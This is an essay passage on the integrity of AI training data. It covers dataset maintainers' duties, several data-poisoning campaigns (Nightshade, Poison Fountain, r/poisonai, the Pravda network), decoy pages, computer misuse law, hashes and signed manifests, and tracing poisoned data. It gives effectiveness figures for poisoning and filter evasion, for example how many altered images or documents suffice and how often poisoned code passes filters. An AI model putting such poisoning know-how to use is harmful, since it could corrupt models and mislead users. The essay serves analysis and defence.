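Some datasets avoid part of the conflict because of what they contain. The maintainers of *Public Domain 12M* (2024) believe all of its images are out of copyright, so they store copies themselves. When they have to remove an image, they replace it with a similar one from about 25 million spares. This keeps the dataset the same size and roughly the same quality, although two people with different versions will still have trained on different images. When a dataset is a list of links, people can have trained on different images even with the same version, which is why *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*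 (2024) calls LAION an unstable benchmark.

Publishing a list of pages to leave out is cheaper than rewriting the archive. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published a registry of websites whose owners had sent it legal opt-out requests, so that its users would know about them. But the News Media Alliance objected that the registry includes no instruction not to use the material, and that some of its members had been waiting more than two and a half years for removals. In June 2026 another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter accusing Common Crawl of confirming removals and later blaming the cost of technical problems for not carrying them out (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). Skrenta declined to comment on the letter specifically.

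These publishers object to unpaid copying, and their pages are presumably genuine. But the cook whose page someone altered before the crawl would face the same obstacle, however quickly she corrected her site. An owner who can show that a page was tampered with has an even stronger case than the publishers for at least a warning, because developers also want to know about that page.

### What hosting platforms check

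Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and for passwords or keys included by accident. It also flags suspicious code in pickle files, which can run commands when opened. Its scans haven't caught everything. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in February 2024 researchers found roughly 100 models there with malicious code that ran on any machine that loaded them.

These checks protect the computer that opens the file. They don't screen for false medical advice or poisoned documents written in ordinary English. If a dataset is only a list of links, they don't scan the linked images either. Hugging Face leaves it to uploaders to describe where the data came from, choose a licence and decide whether to fix a reported problem.

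The platform handles versions well. It keeps a history of each dataset and gives every saved version an identifier, which a developer can use to request exactly the same files later. But many people download only the latest version, and an uploader can delete a dataset.

A platform can't reasonably be expected to judge the truth of everything people upload, but it can do some things better than any uploader. It can block downloads of a withdrawn dataset for everyone at once and leave a notice in its place. It can also list the hosted models whose uploaders have declared the dataset as a source. The Stanford report called on Hugging Face to provide better ways to report and remove links to abuse images. Hugging Face told O'Brien and Hadero that it regularly worked with regulators and child safety groups to remove such material.

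### How much to ask of people who give data away

Maintainers can reasonably object that they never agreed to these duties. LAION describes its resources as limited, and Common Crawl's small team looks after many petabytes of data. Most of their users pay nothing and never contact them, and the licences usually disclaim any promise about quality. LAION also "strongly" advises against using its datasets in industry, especially against building products on them in their original form.

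A maintainer who says a dataset is for research shifts some responsibility to companies that ignore this, but less if the maintainer knows that companies use the data anyway. LAION acknowledges that industry often trains models on open datasets, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, helped fund LAION-5B. The maintainer still has a duty to warn users about defects, because researchers need to know about them as much as companies do.

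What maintainers owe should depend on how much it costs them. Version names and a notice on the download page cost as little as publishing hashes if the maintainer plans for them before release. Rewriting old archives can cost more than a small nonprofit has, but the nonprofit still shouldn't tell a publisher that a removal is under way when the files aren't changing.

Sources disagree about whether Common Crawl could afford to do more. News Media Alliance calculates that more than 60% of the money donated to it in 2024 came from donors connected to AI companies or data brokers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Common Crawl says donations from organisations including AI companies are a small fraction of its operating needs. Both could be true, because the first claim is about the share of donations and the second is about the share of operating needs. But the companies that benefit most from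 the archive already donate to it, and they could pay for removals and corrections as well as more crawling.

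## Whether website owners owe scrapers honest content

Unlike dataset maintainers, who want people to use their data, most website owners never offered their pages as training material, and some now publish content meant to waste a crawler's time or damage a model. Whether they wrong anyone depends on what they publish, what they intend it to do, and who can tell that it isn't genuine.

| Practice | Example | Aim | Openness |
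|---|---|---|---|
| Altering one's own pictures | Nightshade | Make training on unlicensed pictures cost more | The tool is public, but the changes are hard to see |
| Serving decoy pages | AI Labyrinth | Waste the time of crawlers that ignore instructions | Cloudflare announced it, and obedient crawlers avoid it |
| Sabotage | Poison Fountain, r/poisonai | Damage models or make them repeat nonsense | The campaigns are public, but Poison Fountain's pages look genuine |
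| State propaganda | The Pravda network | Get chatbots to repeat a government's claims | The sponsors usually hide |

### Pictures that artists alter themselves

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2023) describes a tool that artists can run on their pictures before posting them. It changes the pixels slightly, so a person still sees a car but a model trained on the picture learns to associate the word "car" with cows. This can work because most words are paired with few pictures in the training data. In a LAION dataset of 600 million captioned images, more than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images.

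The researchers tested the tool on a model they trained from scratch and on existing models they updated with new pictures. About 50 altered pictures were enough to make Stable Diffusion XL, then a leading open model, draw cows when asked for cars. When they attacked 250 words at once, the model got worse at drawing everything. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, it scored 39.6, compared with 15.0 for the clean model and 49.4 for random noise.

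The team defends Nightshade by arguing that artists have no other way to make developers respect a refusal. MediaNama (2024) quotes them as saying that the goal "is not to break models" but to make unlicensed pictures more expensive to train on. But Nightshade can deter developers only if it can break models, and the paper says it is meant to corrupt the base model for all users.

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, but the downloads don't show that it has damaged any commercial model. Developers also have countermeasures. *LightShed*, a detection method, identified 99.98% of Nightshade images without wrongly flagging any clean ones. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that ordinary image models can now remove many kinds of protective alteration.

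If the developer throws the altered picture away, the artist gets what they wanted. *Data Leverage* (2020) compares this outcome to a strike in which people withdraw their data. But the artist gains nothing if the developer cleans the picture and trains on it anyway.

### Decoy pages for crawlers that ignore instructions

In March 2025, Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, launched AI Labyrinth, a tool that website owners can choose to turn on. When Cloudflare detects a crawler that ignores a site's instructions to stay away, it adds hidden links that lead to a network of AI-generated pages. The crawler spends its time on those pages instead of the real site, and Cloudflare learns to recognise it.

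Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) argues that blocking a crawler alerts its operator, who then changes tactics. It describes the decoy pages Cloudflare serves instead as "real and related to scientific facts" but irrelevant to the site, because the company didn't want to spread misinformation. A language model wrote the pages, so some may still contain mistakes. According to Cloudflare's product documentation, *AI Labyrinth*, crawlers that respect no-crawl instructions will safely ignore the links to these pages.

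Cloudflare offers no evidence that the decoys have changed a trained model, and that isn't their main purpose. There is better evidence about similar mazes built by individual programmers, which usually serve gibberish. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, searched two of the crawls behind FineWeb, which together contain more than 443 million documents, and found one page from a maze called Nepenthes. They also ran a crawler on a local copy of another maze, Iocaine. After 1,500 requests, the crawler still had 5,053 addresses left to visit, while on an ordinary site built for comparison it ran out after 395 requests.

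### Sabotage

Poison Fountain is a service that generates faulty code and false text for website owners to pass on to AI crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues date its release to December 2025, and it became widely known in January 2026. Red Hot Cyber, citing *The Register*, reports that five anonymous people run it, some of whom work for major American AI companies.

However, they are open about their aim. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes the project's website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." The project's members consider AI a threat to the human species and think regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

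Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked a sample of 322 documents from the service by hand and found errors in 68%. They then ran a larger collection through the filters that developers have published. The code passed 93.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary GitHub code (95.0%). The text passed between 0.1% and 50.8% of the time, depending on the filters.

Few of these documents seem to have reached the filters. The researchers found 14 in Common Crawl, all from the service's own address. The one independent website they found using Poison Fountain wasn't in the archive. The code filters they tested normally take files from code repositories, not web pages, so the 93.6% figure applies only if someone uploads the code to a repository. The team didn't train any models on the material, and scattered errors may have a weaker effect than the 250 consistent documents in the backdoor experiments.

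Members of the Reddit forum r/poisonai try to get AI systems to repeat absurd stories. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the forum gained 46,000 followers after starting in January. In June 2026, AI answers in the search engine DuckDuckGo included the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which the forum had invented. One post gave the vice president's age as 205 and cited an article written in red crayon. Reddit took no action against the forum because it considered the posts "clearly satire".

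That affected live search, not training. DuckDuckGo uses models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Dellinger, 2026, *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*). The answer appeared within weeks of the invented death, so the models almost certainly took it from search results. Search and training were also confused when a journalist published a fake ranking of reporters who eat hot dogs and chatbots repeated it in less than 24 hours. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, presents this as poisoned training data, but nobody retrains a leading model that quickly. A search answer can become accurate again once the page disappears or the search engine ignores it, but a developer may have to retrain a poisoned model.

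### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers, so some researchers suspect they are aimed at search engines and AI models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues reported in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* that they found disinformation in only 5% of the answers they collected. They thought chatbots cited the network mainly when better sources on a subject were scarce. Neither result shows that the network changed a model during training, because chatbots can find the same pages through search.

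Other governments have tried something similar. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website for a fake American think tank that published about a hundred reports and more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm created the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The column cites reporting that the site was meant to make chatbots give pro-Israel arguments.

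Sponsors who hide their involvement don't usually defend it in public. The nearest thing to a defence is that companies promote themselves too. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on your perspective. But a company that promotes its products under its own name lets readers allow for its bias, which a fake think tank is set up to prevent.

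### The argument that nobody owes scrapers the truth

A website owner who serves junk to crawlers can argue that they owe the scraper nothing, including honest content, because they never agreed to supply the scraper, signed no contract promising accuracy, and can put whatever they like on their own website.

The claim about consent is strongest when crawlers ignore an owner's instruction to stay away. It is weaker for a public page with no such instruction. Tori Noble, in Techdirt, calls automated access to public information a central benefit of an open internet and notes that journalists, researchers and archives depend on it. Many creators accept that people will read their pages but object to some uses. In an article for the University of California, Patringenaru quotes researchers who found that creators want to control how others use their work, "not simply if it is accessible", and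 have no good way to say so online.

AI Labyrinth and Poison Fountain also differ in whether crawlers can opt out. A crawler can avoid Cloudflare's decoys by following the site's instructions. Poison Fountain's own address returns generated junk even when a crawler requests robots.txt, the file for those instructions, so a crawler designed to obey them gets none telling it to leave. Common Crawl may collect the junk and pass it on to researchers who never ignored any site's instructions.

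People can have a duty not to deceive without having promised anything. If a stranger asks for directions, you can refuse to help, but you shouldn't send them towards a cliff. A website owner could likewise have a duty not to deceive a scraper, even without a contract. Most owners have no contract with the scraper, and those who have never used an AI company's products haven't accepted its terms of service.

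Ben Zhao, one of Nightshade's creators, compares the tool to putting hot sauce in your own lunch so that nobody takes it from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. The comparison works well for a picture that the artist made and owns, but less well for posts on r/poisonai, because Reddit owns the site and sells some AI companies access to its posts.

Owning something doesn't entitle you to use it to injure people. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple had to compensate a thief injured by a shotgun they had rigged up in an empty farmhouse. Putting hot sauce in your own lunch to deter a thief affects only the thief, who notices at the first bite. Scrapers, however, usually sell what they make from the data to other people, who may not notice that a fact is false.

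The argument therefore justifies withholding pages, blocking crawlers and serving crawlers harmless, irrelevant text. Website owners have no duty to improve a scraper's product, but that doesn't entitle them to plant falsehoods that other people are likely to believe and act on.

### Harm to people who scraped nothing

The case against poisoning starts with the harm it can do to people who didn't copy anyone's website, such as someone asking a chatbot about a medicine. A person who plants false medical advice in the hope that a model will repeat it can foresee that a user may follow it, and is putting that user at risk to punish someone else.

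Poisoners who hope to change a model can't excuse themselves by calling the harm speculative, even though nobody has shown that any of these campaigns changed a major trained model. The rabies story also reached the public without any model being trained on it.

Poisoners know that many users trust chatbots, perhaps more than they should. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of "a huge risk of collateral damage". Neither users' trust nor a developer's failure to check its data excuses the poisoner.

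The strength of the objection depends on what people publish. If an image generator draws a cow instead of a car, the customer is annoyed but can see the mistake at once. Nightshade can also spoil requests for related subjects, but the harm is rarely dangerous. Decoy pages with accurate content should do even less harm. Faulty code is worse because it can look correct, pass a quick test and end up in software that people depend on. Propaganda can mislead voters even if every chatbot answer sounds reasonable.

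The joke posts are harder to judge. Human readers can see that a story about a 205-year-old vice president isn't serious, so the forum does little to deceive them directly. DuckDuckGo's summary left out the absurd details and presented the death as news. The company deserves much of the blame for the error, but the posters share it if they wanted it to happen.

People who study data poisoning have taken the risk to others seriously. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested how AI systems use poisoned scientific datasets, but kept its data off the public internet. This meant building a special tool, but the team saw no other ethical way to run the test under realistic conditions.

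### Whether poisoning is civil disobedience

Claire Tanner and two colleagues at Monash University suggest, in an article republished by Stuff (2026), that data poisoning may sometimes be ethical civil disobedience. They argue that AI companies operate with state approval in ways that may violate people's rights to privacy, copyright and secure work, and that citizens can be justified in breaking the law to resist serious injustice. They compare poisoning to Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat and to hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls.

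They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious political act against the law, usually aimed at changing the law or government policy. He also expected people who commit such acts to accept the legal consequences, which shows that they are sincere and still respect the law in general.

On that definition, few of the cases qualify:

- **Nightshade** may not break any law, in which case using it is closer to self-defence or lawful protest. Its aim of pushing developers towards paid licences does fit the political purpose Rawls had in mind.
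- **AI Labyrinth** is a commercial security product.
- **Poison Fountain** announces its campaign but hides its members and disguises its pages. One of them told *The Register* that "what's left is weapons", which sounds more like an attempt to disable AI than to persuade the public to regulate it.
- **State propaganda** comes from governments, so it isn't citizens' resistance to their own laws.

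Rawls's definition of civil disobedience is narrow, and other philosophers have defended secret resistance. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas argues that covert or even destructive acts against serious injustice can be justified. People who helped others escape from slavery had good reason to keep it secret. A defender of Poison Fountain could say that its members would lose their jobs if they gave their names.

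Hiding who is responsible is easier to defend than hiding which pages are false. People notice salt in the sugar bowl with their first cup of coffee, and Parks hid nothing, but someone who gets a wrong answer from a poisoned model may never find out. Tanner and her colleagues accept that this is a serious problem, because users trust AI systems too much and poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist.

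Poisoning may also be ineffective as protest. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) doubts that it counts as resistance, partly because companies can adapt to each attack. Thomson, who lectures on digital media, is more sympathetic and sees it as an innovative response to an intrusion on artists' moral rights. Thomson's view seems right for artists who alter their own pictures, but it doesn't justify inventing medical facts.

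### How computer misuse law might apply

Stuff says that the legal position of individual poisoners is unclear and that they may face criminal penalties under US or UK computer misuse laws. Both countries wrote those laws mainly with hackers in mind, and a website owner who puts poisoned data on their own site for crawlers to collect doesn't break into anyone's computer.

In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly cause the transmission of information and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. It defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A prosecutor could argue that a poisoned page is the information and the spoiled model is the damage. The defence could answer that the developer's crawler requested the page and the developer chose to train on it. In *Pulte Homes v.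 Laborers' International Union* (2011), a federal appeals court let a company sue a union that had flooded it with calls and emails, so sending things to a system that is open to the public can violate the Act. Unlike the union, though, a website owner doesn't initiate the contact, because the crawler requests the page.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts that are intended to impair a program or the reliability of data, or are reckless about doing so. A prosecutor therefore wouldn't have to prove that a website owner who poisoned data wanted to do damage, but would have to prove that the owner knew the act was unauthorised. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a teenager had sent his former employer millions of emails, the court held that people who run an email system normally consent to receiving emails, but not ones sent to disrupt it. A developer could argue that it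 likewise consents to receiving web pages, but not ones meant to disrupt its model. The website owner would reply that a developer whose crawler ignores instructions to stay away can't object to what it collects.

Applied to the four practices, the laws seem to point in different directions:

- **Nightshade:** Some critics call it akin to illegal hacking, according to Breen, in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models*. An artist who only wants developers to leave their pictures alone has a good answer on intent in the US. The UK's recklessness test is less comfortable for someone who knows what the tool can do.
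- **AI Labyrinth:** Cloudflare says openly that it wants to "waste the resources" of crawlers, but they can leave whenever they like and had instructions not to enter. This looks like the weakest case for a prosecutor.
- **Poison Fountain:** Its stated wish to "inflict damage" almost repeats the wording of the US law, so intent would be easy to prove. The prosecutor would still need a damaged model and evidence that the service caused it.
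- **Propaganda and joke posts:** Publishing opinions or satire on a public website is hard to describe as computer misuse, and free speech law protects much of it in the US. Laws on foreign influence, such as the US requirement for foreign governments' agents to register, fit covert propaganda better.

No well-known case in either country has tested these laws against someone who poisoned training data through their own website. Landymore's account of Poison Fountain and AdNews's account of the Reddit forum mention no charges or lawsuits. A developer that sued would have to show what was in its corpus, which most commercial developers prefer to keep secret.

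### What a developer should expect from its sources

A developer that scrapes the web has to assume that some sources want to mislead it. Suing them won't repair the model, and many are anonymous or beyond the reach of the developer's courts. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, guidance from the UK law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, advises organisations to get data integrity warranties from their AI suppliers. A developer can give its customers such a warranty, but it can't get one from a stranger trying to sabotage it.

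The easiest precaution for scrapers is to obey websites' instructions not to crawl them. Doing so avoids AI Labyrinth altogether and removes one of the main reasons people give for using Nightshade. It doesn't protect scrapers from propagandists, who want crawlers to visit, or from people who object to AI itself.

Developers can also read what their opponents say in public. All three sources of junk that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found in Common Crawl had appeared in Reddit discussions, so a developer could have blocked them. A blocklist built this way will always be incomplete. Poison Fountain writes a new document for every request, so checking for hashes of known poison won't catch the next one.

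The remaining option is to check what the documents say. A published filter that rates educational value scored Poison Fountain's text slightly above ordinary FineWeb pages. Running code and looking up factual claims would be better tests. Language models can't yet find the errors reliably. Human reviewers of Poison Fountain's documents agreed with one another at 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while six language models agreed with the reviewers at 0.16 to 0.57. For subjects where a mistake could injure someone, developers still need reviewers who know enough to spot it.

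## What provenance records can and cannot prove

A developer that finds a sabotaged page in its corpus needs to know where the page came from and who else has a copy. Provenance records are meant to help with both, but "provenance" can refer to three different things: a description written by the maintainer, an inventory that software can read, and evidence that an outsider can check without trusting the maintainer. A dataset can come with a detailed description and inventory and still give a developer no way to tell whether its copy is intact.

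### Descriptions written by the maintainer

The best-known kind of description is the datasheet. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of characteristics and test results. It gives a long list of questions for maintainers about why they made a dataset, what is in it, how they collected and cleaned it, and who looks after it. Data cards are a lighter version of datasheets.

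Some of the questions are directly relevant to tampering. One is whether the dataset relies on outside resources such as websites, whether anyone guarantees that these will "remain constant, over time", and whether an archived copy exists. For a list of image links, an honest response would usually be that it relies on websites, with no such guarantee and no archived copy. That would warn a developer, before it downloads anything, that images may have been swapped. Others cover corrections, updates and old versions.

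ML documentation standards include no questions about attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025) proposes adding some, including whether anyone has successfully attacked the dataset before and whether the maintainer will issue security updates. Appel acknowledges that the answers could also help attackers. This worry is fair for a list of current defences, but less so for a list of past attacks, which people who already have the data need to know about.

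A datasheet can't show that a copy of a dataset is intact, even if the maintainer is honest. Gebru and colleagues say they didn't design datasheets to verify a dataset's contents or to track its provenance and versions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that no registry should accept a training dataset without a datasheet. That would be a reasonable rule, but a maintainer who had unknowingly collected poisoned pages could still satisfy it.

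Maintainers also leave out much of what would help after an attack. For *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four platforms. They found a licence for 79%, some account of how the data was acquired for 53%, and collection dates for only 19%. None of the pages listed known errors or explained what happens to old versions. The study first appeared in 2023, and some of the missing information may have been in papers elsewhere.

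Less popular datasets have worse documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined 7,433 dataset cards, Hugging Face's form of datasheet, and found that 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all the recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets nobody had downloaded. In a sample of 321 cards, *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found that only 18% documented who the data came from.

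### Inventories that software can read

A program can't easily search thousands of datasheets for everyone who used a particular file, so inventories put the same sort of information into fixed fields. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes datasets. SPDX and CycloneDX began as formats for listing software components, and both now have entries for datasets and models. When such a list covers an AI system, people call it an AI bill of materials. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published a similar set of fields for data that businesses exchange.

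Only some of the fields help with tampering.

| Format | Fields that help with tampering | Fields about permission or privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Croissant 1.1 | Hash of each file, version, whether the data is still changing, sources and processing steps | Licence, permitted uses, consent restrictions |
| SPDX 3 | Hashes, how to obtain the data (including by running a scraping script), how it is updated, which models trained on it | Licence, confidentiality, presence of sensitive personal information |
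| CycloneDX | Hashes, and the names of the data's owners, stewards and custodians | Licence, classification of sensitive data |
| Data & Trust Alliance | Supplier, original source, date of this version and the previous one, how the data was generated | Licence, consent documents, intended use, copyright |

A licence field states what a developer may do with the data but doesn't show whether the data has changed. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires a licence entry for every dataset, but lets maintainers omit the SHA-256 hashes that would reveal changes to the files, though it says hashes are "strongly recommended" for datasets with versions.

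A filled-in hash field may not be usable either. In the specification's examples, one value labelled SHA-256 has 32 characters and another has 40, but a real SHA-256 value has 64. These are only illustrations, but a maintainer who copied the mistake would publish a record that even the correct file would not match.

The specification also advises maintainers not to give hashes for files they expect to update, because the check would fail after every legitimate change. The files that change most often therefore go unchecked. Where possible, it is better to use another arrangement the specification describes, in which the maintainer writes each day's data to a new file, hashes it once and never changes it.

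MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets carry Croissant metadata and that Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1, which can link a file to its sources and to the people or programs that processed it. The dataset count is weak evidence of how many maintainers have recorded where their data came from, because platforms such as Hugging Face can generate the technical fields automatically from the files, but someone has to supply the history.

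In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) looked for that history in 602 papers describing datasets. On average, the papers contained enough information to fill 19.2 of Croissant's 30 fields. More than 99% named the dataset and its creators, but fewer than a quarter gave the collection period. The researchers used a language model to do the counting, and people checked its output for only 102 of the papers. Since 2026, the NeurIPS conference has required authors who submit datasets to include Croissant's responsible-AI fields, which should lead more of them to record this information.

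The human checkers agreed on a dataset's publisher slightly less often than expected by chance. Some named the platform that hosted the dataset, while others named the conference where the paper appeared or the authors' employer. A developer with a tampered file would have the same trouble deciding whom to contact, even with a complete record.

### Evidence that an outsider can check

A hash is evidence because anyone with the file can recompute it. Many developers don't know that hashes are available. In *File checksums*, a Hugging Face discussion, jwkirchenbauer asked for a list of hashes for the Dolma dataset because large downloads were difficult to verify without one. A Hugging Face employee replied that the platform already stores each large file under its SHA-256 hash.

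Those hashes come from the platform that serves the files, so they don't help much if someone has taken over the platform. The maintainer can offer stronger evidence by putting all the hashes in one list, called a manifest, and digitally signing it with a private key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this list.

A signature doesn't stop the maintainer, or a thief with the private key, from changing the data and signing a new list with an old date. Other people can detect that only if they kept the original list. Common Crawl has announced plans to publish the hashes of its crawls through the company Constellation on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can easily rewrite. Newspapers or libraries could serve the same purpose if they are independent and keep the hashes they receive.

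Content Credentials is a standard for signing individual pictures, videos and other media. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. A camera or editing program attaches a signed statement of how it made or changed the file, and a hash of the content. If someone later alters the file without adding a new statement, the hash no longer matches.

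Signed credentials could help with an index dataset. Suppose the maintainer records that a photographer signed a picture, and the buyer of an expired domain later replaces it. The buyer can't sign the replacement in the photographer's name, so its signature won't match the record. But most pages and pictures on the web don't have credentials, and many websites strip them from uploads, so a missing credential isn't suspicious. Shrinking a picture, as img2dataset does by default, also breaks the match between the picture and its credential, so a developer would have to check each credential first. A valid credential identifies the signer and the recorded edits, but it doesn't show whether the picture is misleading.

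### Recalling an altered shard

In this invented example, a nonprofit crawls six million web pages on 1 March and stores them in six files, called shards, of a million pages each. Real crawls have far more files. Common Crawl's release notes for February 2026 (Foppiano) list 100,000 files for the robots.txt records alone.

1. The nonprofit computes the SHA-256 hash of each shard as soon as it has finished writing it.
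2. It puts the six hashes, the file names and the date in a manifest, signs it and publishes it.
3. In June, a developer downloads shard 3 and gets a hash that doesn't match the manifest. A second download gives the same wrong hash, so a bad connection is unlikely to be the cause.
4. The nonprofit checks its backups. The one from 1 April matches the manifest and the one from 1 May doesn't, so someone altered the file in April. Comparing the two backups identifies 40 changed pages.
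5. Two maintainers had built datasets from shard 3, and each recorded the hash of the copy it used. Dataset A, built in March, used the original. Dataset B, built in May, used the altered copy.
6. The maintainer of dataset B searches for the 40 pages. Its filters had removed 28, and the other 12 are all in one of its own shards, B7.
7. The nonprofit and the maintainer of dataset B publish a notice with the hashes of the altered shard 3 and of B7. Developers compare these with their own training records.

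Five developers had trained models on one of the two datasets, and what they can conclude depends on their records.

| Model | What the developer recorded | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dataset A, with hashes | The model is unaffected |
| 2 | Dataset B, with hashes, including B7 | The model trained on the altered pages |
| 3 | Dataset B, with hashes, but without B7 in the mixture | The model is unaffected |
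| 4 | "Dataset B", with no version or hashes | The developer can't rule it out |
| 5 | Nothing | Nobody knows to warn the developer |

Recording a source's name isn't enough to show that a dataset is safe. Datasets A and B both came from "shard 3", and only the hashes show that A is safe. The hashes also show that the maintainer of dataset B could have caught the change in May by comparing its copy with the manifest.

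This works like the food recalls that Sheh and Geappen use as a comparison, with a hash in place of the batch number. If a mill recalls one batch of flour, bakeries that used other batches can keep selling, just as the developers of models 1 and 3 can keep using their models. Unlike a batch number, a hash can be computed by anyone who has the data, even if the label is missing.

The comparison is weaker once the model has been trained. A shop can throw away the bread, and customers will eat or discard the rest within weeks, but people can keep copies of a model for years. Training also mixes all the data together, so the developer may have to retrain the model from scratch to remove the effects of 12 pages. Food manufacturers must track their suppliers, while many developers can choose whether to keep or publish records of their data sources.

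In practice, most recalls would fail when they reached the models. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face and found that only 7.1% declared any training dataset. Models that people use are better documented. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) generated bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each, and found a dataset entry for 39% and a licence for 73%. But a dataset entry can be just a name, as it is for model 4.

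When LAION withdrew LAION-5B, the models trained on it needed this kind of recall. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that nobody could automate the recall because no software connected the dataset to those models.

Maintainers can still help developers trace defects with little effort. Common Crawl's *Errata* page gives the earliest and latest crawl affected by each known defect. One wrong label, for instance, first appears in a crawl from 2013 and last appears in one from 2026. A developer that recorded which crawls it used can look up the relevant defects in minutes. Maintainers could use the same format to report tampered pages.

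### Pages that were malicious before the first hash

Now suppose the attacker changes the same 40 pages on the original websites on 28 February, the day before the crawl. Every hash matches, as with the cook's page that an intruder changed before the crawl, and now the signature is valid too.

No improvement to the manifest would solve this. The website owners would have to sign their pages before the crawl, and even then an intruder who controlled a website might be able to sign the altered pages too.

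If someone discovers the attack by other means, a manifest can be the fastest way to find everyone who needs a warning, even if it was nearly useless for detecting the attack. A pharmacist might notice a wrong dose, or a website owner might find signs of a break-in and tell the nonprofit. The nonprofit could then look up the page's shard and run the same recall, except that dataset A would now be affected as well.

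### Proving what a model was trained on

The recall also relied on developers' records of their own training. A developer could leave B7 out of its record by mistake, or to avoid an expensive retraining. Hashing the finished model wouldn't expose the omission because, as Cesarano and Monperrus explain, the hash identifies the model file but doesn't show how the developer produced it. An outsider can't check the record by repeating the training either, because small differences in hardware and in the order of calculations lead to different parameters each time.

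Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, describe a "proof of training data", which a developer can use to show what data a model was trained on. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training program and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier reruns selected stretches of training and checks that the results are close enough to the saved copies. Because models briefly overfit to recent data, the verifier can also test whether each saved copy performs unusually well on the text it was supposedly just trained on. The researchers caught many kinds of cheating this way, including every attack known from earlier work.

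Poisoning is hard to detect with such a method because the verifier has to tolerate small differences between runs, and 250 extra documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens might make a difference too small to notice. The verifier also needs access to the data, which commercial developers are reluctant to give.

Cryptographers can get around the second problem with a zero-knowledge proof, which can convince someone that a calculation was done correctly without showing them the inputs. But these proofs are very slow to produce. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with 10 million parameters. The largest Olmo 3 model has 3,200 times as many parameters, and training one like it takes many thousands of steps.

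Signed statements are a more practical option. Erfan and colleagues mention one tool that produces a signed bill of materials during training and another that uses special hardware to tie a model to the hashes of its training data. Outsiders still have to trust whoever runs the signing system or makes the hardware. If an attacker controls the training computers, the system may issue a valid statement about a poisoned run. Cesarano and Monperrus add that hardware-based methods don't yet work at the scale of the largest training runs.

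One proposal is to reduce how much of the record must be taken on trust. Cleaning and sorting the data can give identical results every time, so an outsider with the files can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Only the training itself would then need signed statements. The hash checks would cover most of the steps that matter for data tampering. But even a perfect proof would show only that the developer trained on the listed data, which could still be poisoned.

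### Tracing an answer back to its training text

An investigator may have to start with a bad answer instead of a bad file. For models with open corpora, Ai2 has built a tool that helps. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the training data:

- It searches an index of the whole training text for the longest matching passages, without reading the corpus from beginning to end.
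- It keeps those made up of the least common words, because a phrase like "it is important to" would match millions of pages.
- It retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining passage and ranks them by their relevance to the conversation.

The search covers about 4.6 trillion tokens and takes less than five seconds on average. If the hospital's model had an open corpus, an outsider could enter the doctor's question, select the wrong dose in the answer and perhaps find several of the altered pages. The pages' web addresses would show whether they came from the same few websites, and the recall could begin.

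Ai2 warns that a match doesn't prove the page caused the answer. The model may have learned the dose from other pages that word it differently, which the tool won't find. The tool also works poorly for finding a backdoor if the person searching doesn't know the trigger.

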